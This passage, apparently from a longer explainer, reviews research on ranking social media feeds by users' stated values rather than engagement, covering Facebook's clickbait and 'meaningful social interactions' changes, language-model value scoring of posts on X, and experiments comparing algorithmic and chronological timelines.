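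Participants gave significantly more coins to high-quality sources but didn't engage with them significantly more. Some of this gap may come from the design, since Kim and colleagues told people to react instinctively against a timer in one task and let them deliberate in the other. The study also can't show how common the gap is, because they wanted to learn how people explain it and so excluded four people who didn't have one.

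In the interviews, each participant chose one of three fictional users: a liberal activist, an undecided 18-year-old or a young conservative. The participant named the values that should guide that person's feed, then ranked or discarded 15 posts. Afterwards, participants saw the same posts ordered by their engagement on Facebook. The participants' feeds had more trustworthy sources near the top, and resembled the engagement ranking even less than randomly ordered feeds did. They still included a similar mix of political sides.

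Participants' reasons were often about the whole feed. One participant placed Fox News next to CNN so that the reader wouldn't get only one kind of content. Another hesitated over a post that seemed accurate but likely to set the parties against each other. Eleven participants mentioned accuracy or trustworthiness as a value, nine wanted informative posts, and five wanted entertaining ones.

Most participants found their own feeds more satisfying than the engagement feed. This is only weak evidence for ranking by stated values, because they had just built those feeds themselves and the engagement feed wasn't personalised. Kim and colleagues used fictional users to reduce social desirability bias, since people can be franker about a stranger's feed than their own. But this may also have skewed the choices, because people might give a stranger more science and less gossip than they would want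 themselves.

Four participants had feeds much like the engagement ranking. Two of them had deliberately thought like a social media company, and one of these reasoned that its goal was to keep people on the site. The other two wanted educational, trustworthy feeds but didn't know which sources were reliable. They had trouble recognising posts that fitted their values, and better survey questions wouldn't have solved that.

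### Controls and written requests

People can also tell a platform what they want without waiting for a survey. YouTube lets viewers remove recommendations, choose topics, and delete videos from their history so that those videos no longer affect what they see. These controls are supposed to change the user's own feed, whereas survey answers mostly help to train a model.

Most platforms at the workshop said that only a few per cent of users used any control other than following accounts. One platform had increased use up to tenfold with measures such as prompts and more visible buttons. A participant in Kim and colleagues' study complained that the existing controls are often hidden in settings.

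Low use of a setting doesn't prove that people are content with the default. According to an internal Meta document quoted in a court case, only 0.72% of people chose to hide the number of likes on posts when they had to switch the option on. When Meta hid the numbers by default, 35% left them hidden. That is almost fifty times the share, so most people's settings probably reflect the company's choice more than their own values.

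Controls that people do use can improve recommendations for others. Facebook used negative feedback, such as closing a post with the "x", to predict which posts people would dislike. In a 2022 analysis, adding these predictions to the ranking raised a "worth your time" survey measure by 3.3% and reduced viral inflammatory content by 8 to 10%. These results don't show whether the people who pressed the "x" got the feed they wanted. Some users also report or block posts to harm an opponent or a cause, so platforms limit how much these actions count.

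Written requests could express wishes that no button covers, such as "show me both sides of the housing row, but nothing after ten at night that will make me angry". Some workshop participants thought a language model could turn such requests into changes to a feed. Others doubted that many people would write whole sentences when so few press a button, and pointed out that the system would need a lot of information about each post. Kim and colleagues also suggested written requests in 2026, but left building a stable and efficient system for them to future research.

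People's wishes also change, and some people don't have strong ones. One of Kim and colleagues' participants said that people might feel liberal on some days and different on others, so a written request could go out of date. A written request might still have helped the two participants who wanted trustworthy news but couldn't recognise it, because they could have asked for it and left the platform to decide which sources to trust.

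## Building values into the ranking

If users ask for trustworthy news and leave the platform to decide which sources to trust, its engineers have to turn "trustworthy" into something the ranking can use, as they would with "kind", "informative" or "fair". In *What are you optimizing for?*, Stray, Vendrov and colleagues (2021) treat this as a problem of alignment, AI researchers' word for making a system act on the values of the people it acts for. They define an aligned recommender as one whose recommendations match the goals of its users, its designers and society as a whole.

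### From an essay to a framework

The idea goes back to a 2019 essay, *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area*, in which Vendrov and Nixon tried to persuade effective altruists, who look for the causes where their time and money do most good, to work on recommenders. Their main argument was that this work would help researchers align more powerful AI systems, because recommenders already have billions of users and researchers would quickly learn which methods work. Vendrov and Nixon also guessed that people spend about 2.4 billion hours a day with recommenders. If alignment made those hours 1% better, the gain would be worth a million years of healthy life every year. Vendrov admitted to "very low confidence that these numbers mean anything", and according to a 2021 correction, the evidence of concrete harm from recommenders is weak.

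In the essay, alignment is mainly about users, and a recommender should follow what they would want with more information and more time to think. The 2020 workshop version, by Stray, Adler and Hadfield-Menell, added designers and society to the definition and drew its argument from changes companies had made. The 2021 paper has almost the same text but adds Vendrov and Nixon as authors, with a note that their employer had decided to withhold their names from earlier versions.

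### Clickbait in three steps

Stray and colleagues found that companies trying to improve their recommenders usually used the same process, which the researchers call values engineering. People label examples of a concept, and engineers use the labels to train a classifier, a model that sorts items into categories. The recommender then uses the classifier's output to show more or fewer items that fit the concept. Clickbait was one of the first concepts handled this way.

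In the first step, identification, designers notice a bad outcome and define the concept behind it. Early recommenders showed people whatever they were most likely to click, which rewarded publishers for teasing headlines. Designers noticed that users were clicking on misleading items and leaving soon afterwards, and they called these items clickbait.

Next, the team operationalises the concept by finding a procedure that identifies clickbait on the platform. Yahoo and Facebook tried dwell time, the time a reader spends on a page before coming back. Facebook also compared how many people clicked on a post with how many shared it. Rules like these can't capture even a fairly simple concept, so Facebook and the news app Flipboard later trained classifiers on examples that people had labelled. Stray and colleagues report that the classifiers work better, which they attribute to more human feedback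 and a more flexible model.

Engineers can then train the ranking model to avoid clickbait as well as to find engaging items. When deciding whether to launch a new version, they can also track the share of clickbait in the feed and prefer versions that reduce it. For example, a team might reject a version that raises clicks by 2% and release one that raises them by only 1% but shows less clickbait.

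The third point is serving, when the system puts together a user's feed. Suppose the article that withholds the name of the actor leaving a series has a 30% chance of a click, and a rival article with the name in its headline has a 20% chance. The classifier gives them clickbait probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. If the system multiplies each article's chance of a click by one minus half its clickbait probability, the first scores 0.30 × 0.55 = 0.165 and the second scores 0.20 × 0.95 = 0.19, so the second now ranks first.

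Companies have taken the same steps with harder concepts. Twitter tested a classifier for toxic language as part of a measure of "healthy conversations", and the New York Times used it to sort readers' comments before staff reviewed them. Such classifiers can misjudge what people say in ways that depend on race and gender. Spotify wanted to be fair to musicians and defined a fair playlist as one with artists at different levels of popularity. Engineers can measure this, but a playlist could meet the definition without including any women.

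### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

Facebook's 2018 change was a much larger attempt to promote something good. In late 2017, people were commenting, liking and resharing less than before, according to internal documents that Metz described for CNN Business. Facebook responded with a new measure called meaningful social interactions, which gave points for actions such as likes, comments and replies to event invitations, and took into account how the people involved were connected. Adam Mosseri, then head of News Feed, announced that Facebook would predict which posts people might want to interact with their friends about and show those posts higher in the feed.

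Stray and colleagues describe the measure as an explicit proxy for well-being. It was also a remedy for falling engagement, so the company could benefit from it whether or not anyone's well-being improved. Stray and colleagues noted in 2021 that nobody had published any information about the outcome.

In September of that year, The Wall Street Journal (2021) reported on internal documents about the change. Interactions had begun to pick up again, according to Newser's *Facebook Tweaked Its News Feed, Saw 'Unhealthy Side Effects'*, but staff had warned that the change was making Facebook "an angrier place". Political Wire's *Memos Show How Facebook Rewarded Outrage and Toxicity* (2021) quotes the report as saying that company researchers had found publishers and political parties turning to outrage and sensationalism because such posts drew comments and reactions. Jonah Peretti of BuzzFeed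 had complained in an email that posts that set people arguing about race did well, while articles on self-care and animals had trouble reaching readers.

The points system probably explains much of this, because a furious comment earned points just as a friendly one did. Facebook also counted every emoji reaction, including the angry face, as five likes. Nieman Lab (2021) reports that the company meant this weight to reflect a reaction's greater emotional impact. Facebook started with a reasonable concept but measured it by counting actions.

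It is less certain how much anger the change caused. BuzzFeed depended on Facebook for its audience and had an interest in blaming the algorithm. The researchers also found that misinformation and toxic content were unusually common among reshared posts, but this doesn't show that the 2018 change made the problem worse. Facebook defended its decision and pointed to older partisan divisions, according to Fox Business' *Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan divisions' on history*. The finding about publishers and parties is the most informative because it concerns people who changed what they posted in response to the ranking. Stray (2020) had suggested that companies could manage side effects on communities by monitoring established measures of well-being. If Facebook had published such measures, outsiders could have compared them with the recovery in comments.

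### What values engineering leaves to the designers

Stray and colleagues' main criticism of values engineering is that companies use it to react to problems, often after these have become widespread. Companies also deal with one problem at a time, and a solution can cause a new problem that is harder to measure. For example, switching from ranking by clicks to ranking by time spent may reduce clickbait but increase addiction. Each new concept needs user research, labels, a classifier and testing, which takes months if not years, and a platform may serve millions of communities with different concerns.

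Designers also decide what counts as a problem. They are most likely to notice what troubles them and the people they know, and their moral views influence the definitions they write. Stray and colleagues make four proposals for giving other people more influence.

They first propose better measures of alignment. Governments already use sets of well-being measures that combine how people say they feel ("I am tired"), what they say they did ("I went to work today") and statistics such as the unemployment rate. Researchers could agree on standard tests for each kind of recommender so that, for example, two news apps could compare results. These tests would show a company whether it was doing harm, but not which posts to rank lower.

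### Letting stakeholders vote

The second proposal is to involve users and others in designing and running the system. The example is a 2019 project by Lee and colleagues for a volunteer service that delivers donated food. Drivers, donors, recipients and staff each helped to build a computer model of their own preferences about where donations should go. The system then used these models to vote on their behalf by Borda count, a method that gives an option more points the higher each voter ranks it.

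Suppose there is a vote on where to send a load of bread, with three possible destinations and one model for each group. First place is worth two points, second place one and last place none.

| | Church | School | Shelter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Donors | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Staff | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Recipients | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 3 | 5 | 4 |

The school wins because no model ranks it last, even though more models rank the shelter first. Lee and colleagues reported that their system distributed food better and that people saw it as fairer.

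The result of a Borda count still depends on how many votes each group gets. If the recipients' model counted three times, the shelter would win 8 points to 7. The delivery service could at least identify the groups and ask them. A social network would also have to find someone to represent people who never use it but are affected by it.

### Treating a metric as a clue

The third proposal is that a recommender should keep learning values by interacting with people. One method that Stray and colleagues suggest is inverse reward design, which Hadfield-Menell and others published in 2017. The system treats the metric its designers wrote down as evidence of what they wanted, and not as the goal itself. It then asks how likely each possible goal would have been to lead them to that metric:

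P(goal | metric) ∝ P(metric | goal) × P(goal)

Suppose a team chose watch time as its metric when its main problem was clickbait. It may have wanted people to watch for as long as possible, or it may have wanted satisfied viewers, who at the time watched longer than people fooled by a headline. Either goal would have led to the same metric, so if the two were equally likely before we knew the team's choice, they still are.

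Now the service adds outrage clips. A compilation of them is worth 10 if the goal is long viewing and −5 if the goal is satisfaction, while a good interview is worth 6 either way. A system that treats watch time as the goal shows the compilation, but one that weights both goals equally values the compilation at 2.5 and shows the interview. It could also ask the team which goal they meant.

This protects against a badly chosen metric, but the system recovers the intention of whoever chose the metric. Unless users help to set the metrics, the method would make the recommender follow its designers' intentions more closely, and Stray and colleagues want to reduce the designers' influence. They report no test of the method on a recommender.

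### The monthly review

The last proposal is to rely more on judgements that people make after the event, with information and time to think. A service could show each user a summary of the past month's recommendations and viewing, ask them to reflect on it, and then ask how happy they are with it or how well it fits their goals. Technology companies have used versions of this idea, called "the regret test". Vendrov and Nixon had already proposed a monthly summary of the time a user spent on politics, sport, entertainment and education. The user would enter their ideal division of that time, and the recommender would try to move towards it.

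Someone who watches 300 videos a day would give one monthly rating for about 9,000 videos, so a low score couldn't be traced to particular ones. The rating would be more useful at launch, as a measure in a month-long A/B test. Vendrov and Nixon's version gives the recommender clearer instructions, but only about topics. If a user asks for less politics, the recommender might remove council reports while still showing outrage clips.

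### A shared list of values

Stray and colleagues first released their synthesis in 2022 and published it in a journal in 2024. Its 22 authors include staff of Meta, Google, Spotify and the BBC, as well as Ekstrand, the critic of behaviourism. They aimed more to give companies, researchers and regulators a common vocabulary than to propose new methods. They combined four existing lists of values, discussed the result with about 40 people from universities, companies and civil society, and arrived at 32 values under six themes, from entertainment and mental health to privacy, accuracy and environmental sustainability.

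For each value, an appendix suggests ways to measure it and design changes that could promote it. The synthesis also works through a process that a company might follow, using Stray and colleagues' account of how a news recommender could increase political diversity as its example. A team can start from these before a scandal forces it to act. Almost all the workshop participants lived in the United States, so the authors added ideas from African philosophy, feminist ethics and other traditions, and they say the list of values isn't universal.

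Stray and colleagues point out that a user control that has no effect on the feed can still make users more satisfied, and that users may not notice a control with a large effect. A company that wants to know whether its controls work therefore has to check how they change the feed as well as ask people whether they feel in charge.

### Scoring posts with language models

In 2021, each new concept needed its own labels and classifier. A language model can now score posts for many values at once from written definitions, which removes much of that work. Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2025), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, used GPT-4o to score posts on X for 19 values from a theory by psychologist Shalom Schwartz. Schwartz arranges the values in a circle, with those that share a motive next to each other and those that conflict, such as caring and achievement,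 on opposite sides.

The model reads the text, images and links in a post and scores the post on each value from 0 to 6. Users set a weight for each value with a slider, from −1 for "less" to 1 for "more". The system then ranks posts by the same kind of weighted sum as an engagement ranking, with value scores in place of predicted actions.

Suppose a user sets caring and tolerance to 1, wealth to −0.5 and everything else to 0. The scores in the table are invented.

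| Post | Caring | Tolerance | Wealth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbours drive patients to hospital | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Refugees' bakery has a record year | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Recipe for plum cake | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Joke about the stupidity of another religion's followers | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The cake post and the joke both score 0 because the model gives that score whether a post lacks a value or contradicts it. The system keeps tied posts in X's original order, so the joke will come first if X's algorithm predicted more engagement for it. A user can turn up the tolerance slider to get more posts that express tolerance, but can't use it to push intolerant posts below neutral ones.

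Jahanbakhsh and colleagues tested whether people could recognise a feed ranked by their values. In the first study, 141 Americans filled in a questionnaire about their values, then saw two versions of their own X feed side by side, one ranked by a value important to them and the other by X's algorithm. They picked the one they thought had more content reflecting that value and were right 76% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. If people guessed whenever they couldn't tell, they could tell in about 52% of trials. They were right 90% of the time for caring, but did no better than chance for not upsetting others.

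In the second study, 250 people used the sliders themselves. Those who changed one slider later picked out their feed 73% of the time, and those who changed more than one did so 62% of the time. By the same reasoning, the second group could actually identify their feed in only about 23% of trials. This is still some evidence that the sliders do what people intend, but it doesn't show that people prefer the new feed, because nobody asked them to use it over time.

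Of the 47 people who could move all 19 sliders, most chose weights that resembled their questionnaire answers, but the average correlation was only 0.39. Someone can believe in obeying the law without wanting to read about it. A platform that built feeds from a questionnaire about personal values would therefore misjudge much of what users want to see.

The researchers also found that posts in X's own ranking expressed pleasure and novelty much more than concern for other people or nature. They take this as support for the view that engagement ranking favours individualistic values. But they had only posts that X had already selected, so they couldn't check whether people simply post more about pleasure.

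### A library of 78 values

Schwartz's 19 values may not include the one a user has in mind. In *Alexandria*, Kolluri, Su and colleagues (2025) therefore combined 145 values from six lists, including Stray and colleagues' list. They removed those that a single post can't express and merged those that tended to occur in the same posts, which left 78. Their browser extension collects about 70 posts from a user's feed on X, scores them with a smaller language model and reorders them within five to ten seconds.

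Ten of 12 people who tried the extension in interviews preferred the full library to a single list. One found that the first settings brought up a lot of politics, worked out which values might be responsible, and changed them. This is a simple form of the interactive learning that Stray and colleagues had proposed, though here the user did most of the learning.

In a larger study, Kolluri and colleagues gave 257 people either the full library or one of the six lists. "Equality" got an average weight of 0.50 from people with a single list but 0.07 from people with all 78 values. Kolluri and colleagues suggest that people with more choice replaced it with more precise values, such as tolerance or compassion. That may be so, but the result also means that a platform can change how much equality appears to matter to its users by changing which other values it offers them.

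People with the full library had ten minutes to adjust their feeds and set weights for about 38 values on average, roughly half the total. They are unlikely to have considered each one carefully. People in Jahanbakhsh and colleagues' study had trouble recognising a feed once they had changed more than one slider, so many users of the full library probably couldn't have said what most of their settings did.

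### What a label captures

Both teams compared their model's labels with human ones. On the scale from 0 to 6, GPT-4o's scores differed from the average human rating by 0.95 points, while individual raters differed from the average of the others by 1.07. The model in Alexandria agreed with people on whether a value was present 81% of the time, and its labels were also closer to the human average than a typical person's were.

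These are good results for a cheap method, but each feed is for one reader, who may not see a post as the average person does. Even a label that matched the average rating exactly would differ from a typical rater's own rating by about a point. Average error is also a lenient test for values that most posts don't express, because a model that always predicted 0 would have a fairly low error on them.

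Users can also interpret a value's name differently from its definition. One participant in Kolluri and colleagues' interviews associated "obedient" with "trad wife" videos, which celebrate traditional housewives, and didn't want them. Turning down obedience might remove those videos, but also a film about training sheepdogs. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues renamed several of Schwartz's values because ordinary users didn't understand them, so the values people choose may not be quite the ones he defined. Their model also doesn't account for who wrote a post, although "respect your elders" means something different coming from a grandson than from an 80-year-old politician.

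A classifier that reads one post at a time can't detect some values. Kolluri and colleagues had to leave out "diversity of content", which is a property of a whole feed, and "control over your recommender", which is a property of the platform. Privacy and accountability, both on the list by Stray and colleagues, are similar. A company could therefore score every post for values and still neglect these.

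### Whose values win

The 2021 definition covers users, designers and society, but Stray and colleagues say they don't try to settle how to prioritise different values. They want to develop ways for people to control a recommender. Until people agree on a rule for resolving conflicts between values, the outcome depends on who controls each stage of the ranking.

Both of the newer systems are extensions that can only reorder posts X has already chosen, largely for engagement, so a user who asks for posts expressing achievement gets none if X has supplied none. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues think platforms could do better by considering values earlier, when they gather candidate posts. They also acknowledge that companies often let engagement dominate decisions about what to launch. User controls of this kind may therefore have the least influence where users and the company disagree most.

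Users' choices can also conflict with society's interests. Someone could set tolerance to −1 and see hardly anything that expresses it. Both teams worry that people will limit their feeds to values they already hold. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues suggest limits, such as letting users adjust how common a value is in their feeds only within a range based on the feeds of the whole population. Whoever chose that range would decide how intolerant a feed may be.

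A user's request can also conflict with their own welfare. Stray and colleagues ask what a platform should do if it can infer that someone has an eating disorder and research suggests that dieting videos would make it worse. If the person asks for such videos, showing them would respect the person's choice but might harm their health. The platform would also have to infer an illness that the person may not want it to know about.

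Better tools make these decisions more important. Vendrov and Nixon warned that a company able to reduce anger could also increase it, and that an organisation could use similar controls to bury criticism of itself. Reducing anger, even with good intentions, would also affect people who had good reason to be angry, such as those who protested about the failure to plan for Hurricane Katrina. The platform may have no reason to hide their posts, even if a classifier correctly labels them as angry.

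Kolluri and colleagues would like to see a "marketplace of values", where communities write their own definitions and users subscribe to the ones they want. They leave open which definitions to admit, when two are similar enough to merge, and who should moderate. But they had to decide when to merge values to build their present system. They merged those whose correlation across posts was 0.6 or higher, which removed 33 values from the list before any user saw it.

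## Testing whether users are better served

A company that ranks posts by survey predictions, value labels or an anchored estimate still has to find out whether the new feed serves people better. Engagement figures can't show this, because viewing can fall whether a feed gets better or worse. On the moreish feed in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, making videos easy to stop watching would shorten the average session from 7.5 videos to 5 and raise the user's utility from 0 to 2.5. Filling the feed with dull videos might also cut viewing by a third.

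Milli and colleagues, who built the anchored model of Twitter notifications, looked to educational testing for an alternative. Testers can't observe a pupil's mathematical ability directly either, so they need other ways to show that an exam measures it. Their standard handbook lists five kinds of evidence for validity, the degree to which a measure captures what it should.

### Five kinds of evidence

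Suppose the video app's team wants to show clips that people will be glad the next day to have watched, and has trained a model to score clips for this.

Evidence based on content concerns whether a measure covers the whole definition of the concept. For example, a measure of socio-economic status that includes income but ignores wealth may be incomplete. The team could note which recorded signal bears on each part of its written definition. If the app logs only clicks and viewing time, the team has no direct evidence of how people feel the next day. Milli and colleagues conclude that platforms must give users richer ways to respond, because otherwise no measure based on behaviour will capture value accurately.

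Evidence about cognitive processes concerns why people act as they do. Researchers can ask pupils to think aloud during a reading test to check whether high scorers are just picking the longest answers. The app's researchers could sit with twenty people and ask why they press "not interested". If many are just clearing clips they have seen elsewhere, the model rests on a wrong assumption about what the button means.

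Internal structure concerns whether the parts of a measure fit together as expected. For example, if a test's questions get harder, pupils should do worse on the later ones. The team could check that clips a user watches to the end and sends to a friend usually score higher than clips the same user skips after two seconds. Milli and colleagues gathered only this kind of evidence for Twitter.

Testers also check how a measure relates to other variables. A new measure of depression should agree with existing ones, and agree less with measures of other disorders. The team could ask a random sample of users the next day whether they were glad they watched, keep the answers out of the training data, and compare them with the scores. It should also compare the scores with minutes watched. If that correlation is 0.98, the scores measure little more than watch time. Milli and colleagues would also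 check that scores don't differ with the race or sex of whoever posted the item.

The final kind of evidence is based on the consequences of using a measure. A school might use a maths test to sort pupils into beginner and advanced classes, expecting everyone to learn more as a result. If they don't, the school has reason to reconsider the test. Similarly, the app could rank the feeds of a random half of its users by the new score. If more of those users than of the rest complained or quit, Milli and colleagues would see a reason to revise the measure.

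### What Twitter users said about their timelines

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared Twitter's ranking with what users said they wanted. Between 11 and 27 February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 American adults who used Twitter at least a few times a week. A browser extension covered each person's screen while it collected the first ten tweets that the engagement-based ranking had selected for them. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from the accounts each person followed. This chronological timeline shows what people would see based only on the accounts they chose to follow.

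Participants then answered questions about all the tweets, mixed together in random order. For each tweet, they judged the author's emotions and their own, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it on Twitter. For political tweets, they also said whether the author was hostile to the other political side, and whether reading the tweet made them feel better or worse about each side.

The table gives the difference between the two timelines in standard deviations, a unit based on how much the answers varied in the chronological timeline. A positive number means the engagement-based timeline scored higher.

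| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed by the author, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader, all tweets | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by the reader, all tweets | +0.12 |
| Hostility to the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other side | −0.17 |
| Reader's feelings about their own side | +0.08 |
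| Reader wants tweets like this, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants tweets like this, political tweets | −0.18 |

Of the political tweets that the ranking selected, 62% expressed anger and 46% expressed hostility to the other side, compared with 52% and 38% in the chronological timeline. GPT-4's labels for the same tweets showed a similar pattern, which is a useful check because readers may misjudge how angry their opponents are.

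Readers reported more anger, sadness and anxiety with the ranking, as well as more happiness. Milli and colleagues had expected it to make people happier and less angry, because platforms test their rankings for retention and people presumably come back to what makes them feel good.

Overall, people wanted the ranked tweets slightly more than the chronological ones. But the gain of 0.06 is small given that Twitter's internal tests had shown that the ranking makes people spend more time on the platform. When the tweets were political, people wanted the ranked ones less than the chronological ones.

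The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in a 2020 national survey. Of the participants, 53% were aged 18 to 34, compared with 33% in the survey. They also considered every tweet in turn, including some they might have scrolled past. Twitter's ranking influences whom people follow, so it may already have shaped the chronological timeline, and the study could understate the ranking's full effect as a result.

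### Ranking by stated preference

Milli and colleagues also used the answers to build a third timeline for each person. They scored a tweet 1 if the person wanted more like it, 0 if indifferent and −1 if not, then kept the ten highest-scoring of about twenty tweets. The analysis was exploratory, meaning they hadn't committed to it in advance.

Compared with Twitter's ranking, this timeline had less anger, sadness and anxiety and more happiness. It also had fewer partisan and hostile tweets, but almost entirely because it showed less from the reader's political opponents. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. The timeline was no better than Twitter's at improving how readers felt about either side.

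Under Twitter's ranking, 16% of the political tweets people saw came from the other side, compared with 11% in the chronological timeline. Ranking by stated preference made the feed calmer but reduced this exposure to opposing views.

Ranking tweets by stated preference can produce ties. If someone wants more tweets like fourteen of the twenty, those fourteen get equal scores, but there are only ten places. Milli and colleagues first broke such ties at random, then tried favouring tweets without hostility. The second method greatly reduced hostility and avoided the extra exposure to people's own side. It satisfied stated preferences equally well, because it only chose between tweets with the same score.

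The trade-off may differ on a real platform. Twitter had selected half of the twenty tweets for their predicted engagement, so civil tweets from opponents may have been scarce. A platform could search a much larger pool, but it would have to predict most of each person's answers, whereas the researchers knew them.

It also isn't clear that people who stop to think will always choose a more varied feed. Agan and colleagues found that on Facebook, engagement ranking increased people's exposure to their own racial or religious group, while ranking by stated preference reduced it. Milli and colleagues found the opposite for political groups, and suggest that preferring one's own political side may be partly a considered choice.

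### X since the audit

The audit describes Twitter in February 2023, before the company published its code. That summer, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned American users to X's algorithmic or chronological feed and paid them to stay on their assigned feed for about seven weeks (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). The main results cover 4,965 people.

Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations. Neither this switch nor the opposite one significantly affected well-being. The algorithm therefore increased use of X without making people detectably more or less satisfied with their lives. But life satisfaction also depends on work, health and family, so it is an imprecise measure of how well a feed orders posts.

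Switching the algorithm on also moved people's views on policy and current events in a conservative direction, by 0.12 standard deviations. Switching it off didn't move them back. Gauthier and colleagues say this is partly because the algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, and people kept following those accounts on the chronological feed.

About three-quarters of the participants were already using the algorithmic feed when the study began, and an experiment that only switched it off would have found no political effect. To learn how its ranking affects people, a platform needs to include some people in its tests who haven't used it yet.

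Neither switch changed how participants felt about one party relative to the other, but readers in the Twitter audit felt worse about their opponents after reading the ranked tweets. Both findings could be right if such reactions fade or are too weak to change a general attitude.

*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) examines whether X promotes posts that match people's own values. In September and October 2024, the researchers collected the feeds of 715 Americans, along with the posts that X could have shown them from accounts they followed. A language model scored the posts for Schwartz's 19 values, and the researchers compared these scores with the participants' values.

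Posts from followed accounts matched people's values moderately well, with an average rank correlation of 0.30. The values that X promoted when ranking those posts correlated at −0.15 with people's own, so the ranking tended to slightly favour values that people cared about less. The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04). In a repeat of the study, the correlation was again negative for Democrats but slightly positive for Republicans.

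The data also complicate Jahanbakhsh and colleagues' earlier suggestion that engagement ranking favours individualistic values, which was based only on posts X had selected. Epstein and colleagues, who also had the posts X didn't select, found that X promoted individualistic values slightly more than collective ones overall. But it most strongly promoted tradition, obeying rules and the security of society, which Schwartz counts as collective values. X demoted posts about caring for others.

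Epstein and colleagues suspect replies are part of the explanation. The posts people liked or reposted tended to fit their values, but the posts they replied to fitted much less well, and for Democrats the correlation was slightly negative. X gave replies far more weight than likes, so Democrats may be arguing with posts they object to and being shown more of them as a result. The evidence is thin. It comes from 961 actions by 149 people, and only about 65 of those actions were replies, going by the rate the paper reports. Epstein and colleagues say the explanation still needs a causal test.

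A mismatch between someone's feed and their values also doesn't prove that they dislike the feed. When people set their own weights in the slider study, their choices correlated only modestly with their questionnaire answers.

### Articles people want and articles they wish they wanted

A more direct test is to give people recommendations based on their considered wishes and ask what they think of them. *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* (Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues, 2023) describes such a test with news articles. The researchers first asked 898 people how much they *actually* wanted to read each of 52 articles and how much they would *ideally* want to, then used the answers to train models to predict both kinds of preference.

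In the main experiment, 6,488 new participants reacted to 42 of the articles. Each then got a recommendation from the remaining ten, chosen by predicted actual preference, by predicted ideal preference or at random. Participants could accept the recommendation or choose a random article instead, but everyone was given the recommended article to read, so the ratings didn't come only from people who had accepted it.

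The main comparison covers the 2,504 people for whom the actual and ideal models disagreed. For example, the ideal model was more likely to suggest personal finance tips, while the actual model was more likely to suggest a story about a celebrity paternity scandal. Among people who received the actual model's recommendation, 52% chose to read it, compared with 40% of those who received the ideal model's. The table gives each group's average ratings on a seven-point scale.

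| Rating | Actual preference | Ideal preference |
|---|---|---|
| Enjoyed reading the article | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off after reading it | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt their time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Thought the company had their interests at heart | 3.43 | 4.00 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |

People given ideal-preference recommendations also said they would pay about 19% more for the service. Khambatta and colleagues got ten of their eleven predictions right, but wrongly expected people given actual-preference recommendations to be more likely to read similar articles in future.

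Whether the ideal recommendations served people better depends on what the service is for. They would be the better choice for a service that aims to recommend what people would endorse on reflection, but not for one that people use to relax after work.

The loss of clicks may matter more than it seems, because a recommendation can't help people who ignore it. If a rating of 1 for feeling better off means no benefit, and only people who choose an article read it, the average benefit per recommendation is 0.40 × 2.91 = 1.16 for the ideal model and 0.52 × 2.20 = 1.14 for the actual one. This calculation is rough because points on a rating scale aren't units of benefit, but it suggests that most of the ideal model's advantage could disappear in an ordinary feed. A recommender could try to avoid this by choosing articles that score fairly well on both kinds of preference.

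The ratings may also overstate how much the ideal model helps people. People might say that finance tips made them better off because that seems the proper answer, whether or not they ever use the tips. Since each person read only one article, the experiment can't show whether anyone would still be using the service a month later.

### Changing real feeds from outside

For a long time, only the platforms could test a new ranking on people's own feeds, and fear of lawsuits or lost revenue limited what they were willing to try. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024), Piccardi and colleagues used a browser extension that reorders X's feed as people browse, without the company's permission. Moving posts that expressed partisan hostility up or down changed how people felt about the two parties. According to the Twitter audit, moving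 such posts down in this experiment didn't reduce liking and sharing.

A competition, the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, has since tried the approach on a larger scale. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, expert judges scored the finalists, and the organisers then picked five algorithms and tested them on Facebook, X and Reddit from September 2024 to February 2025. The experiment randomly assigned 9,386 people, and the extension could add and remove posts as well as reorder them. The organisers present the results in *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* as the start of a method that others can replicate.

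Those results differ from a large study of Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 election, in which chronological feeds had no detectable effect on polarisation. The organisers think this is because the Meta research tested different changes, such as chronological feeds and fewer reshares, and didn't promote posts that bridge political divides. Another possible reason, suggested by Gauthier and colleagues' experiment, is that switching off an algorithm may not undo what people have learned or whom they have followed.

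The organisers also expect larger effects if a platform adopted such an algorithm, partly because the extension worked only on desktop computers and people mostly use social media on their phones. Less polarised users might also share material that is less polarising, and politicians and journalists might adapt to a ranking that rewards it. This is plausible, but producers could also learn to imitate the style of bridging posts without the substance, and an experiment on a small fraction of users can't show which would happen.

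Lower polarisation also doesn't show that users prefer the new feed. They may become less hostile to the other party but find the feed boring, or enjoy it and remain as hostile as before. Steady engagement doesn't show which feed they would choose either. Researchers could ask participants to compare the two feeds, or offer to leave the extension running after the study and count how many keep it.

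### Tests that last a year

Some effects take longer to appear than most experiments last. Teasing headlines can win a two-week A/B test because readers need time to learn that the articles disappoint them. A company can detect these slower effects with a holdout, a randomly chosen group of users who keep the old version for a long time while everyone else gets the changes.

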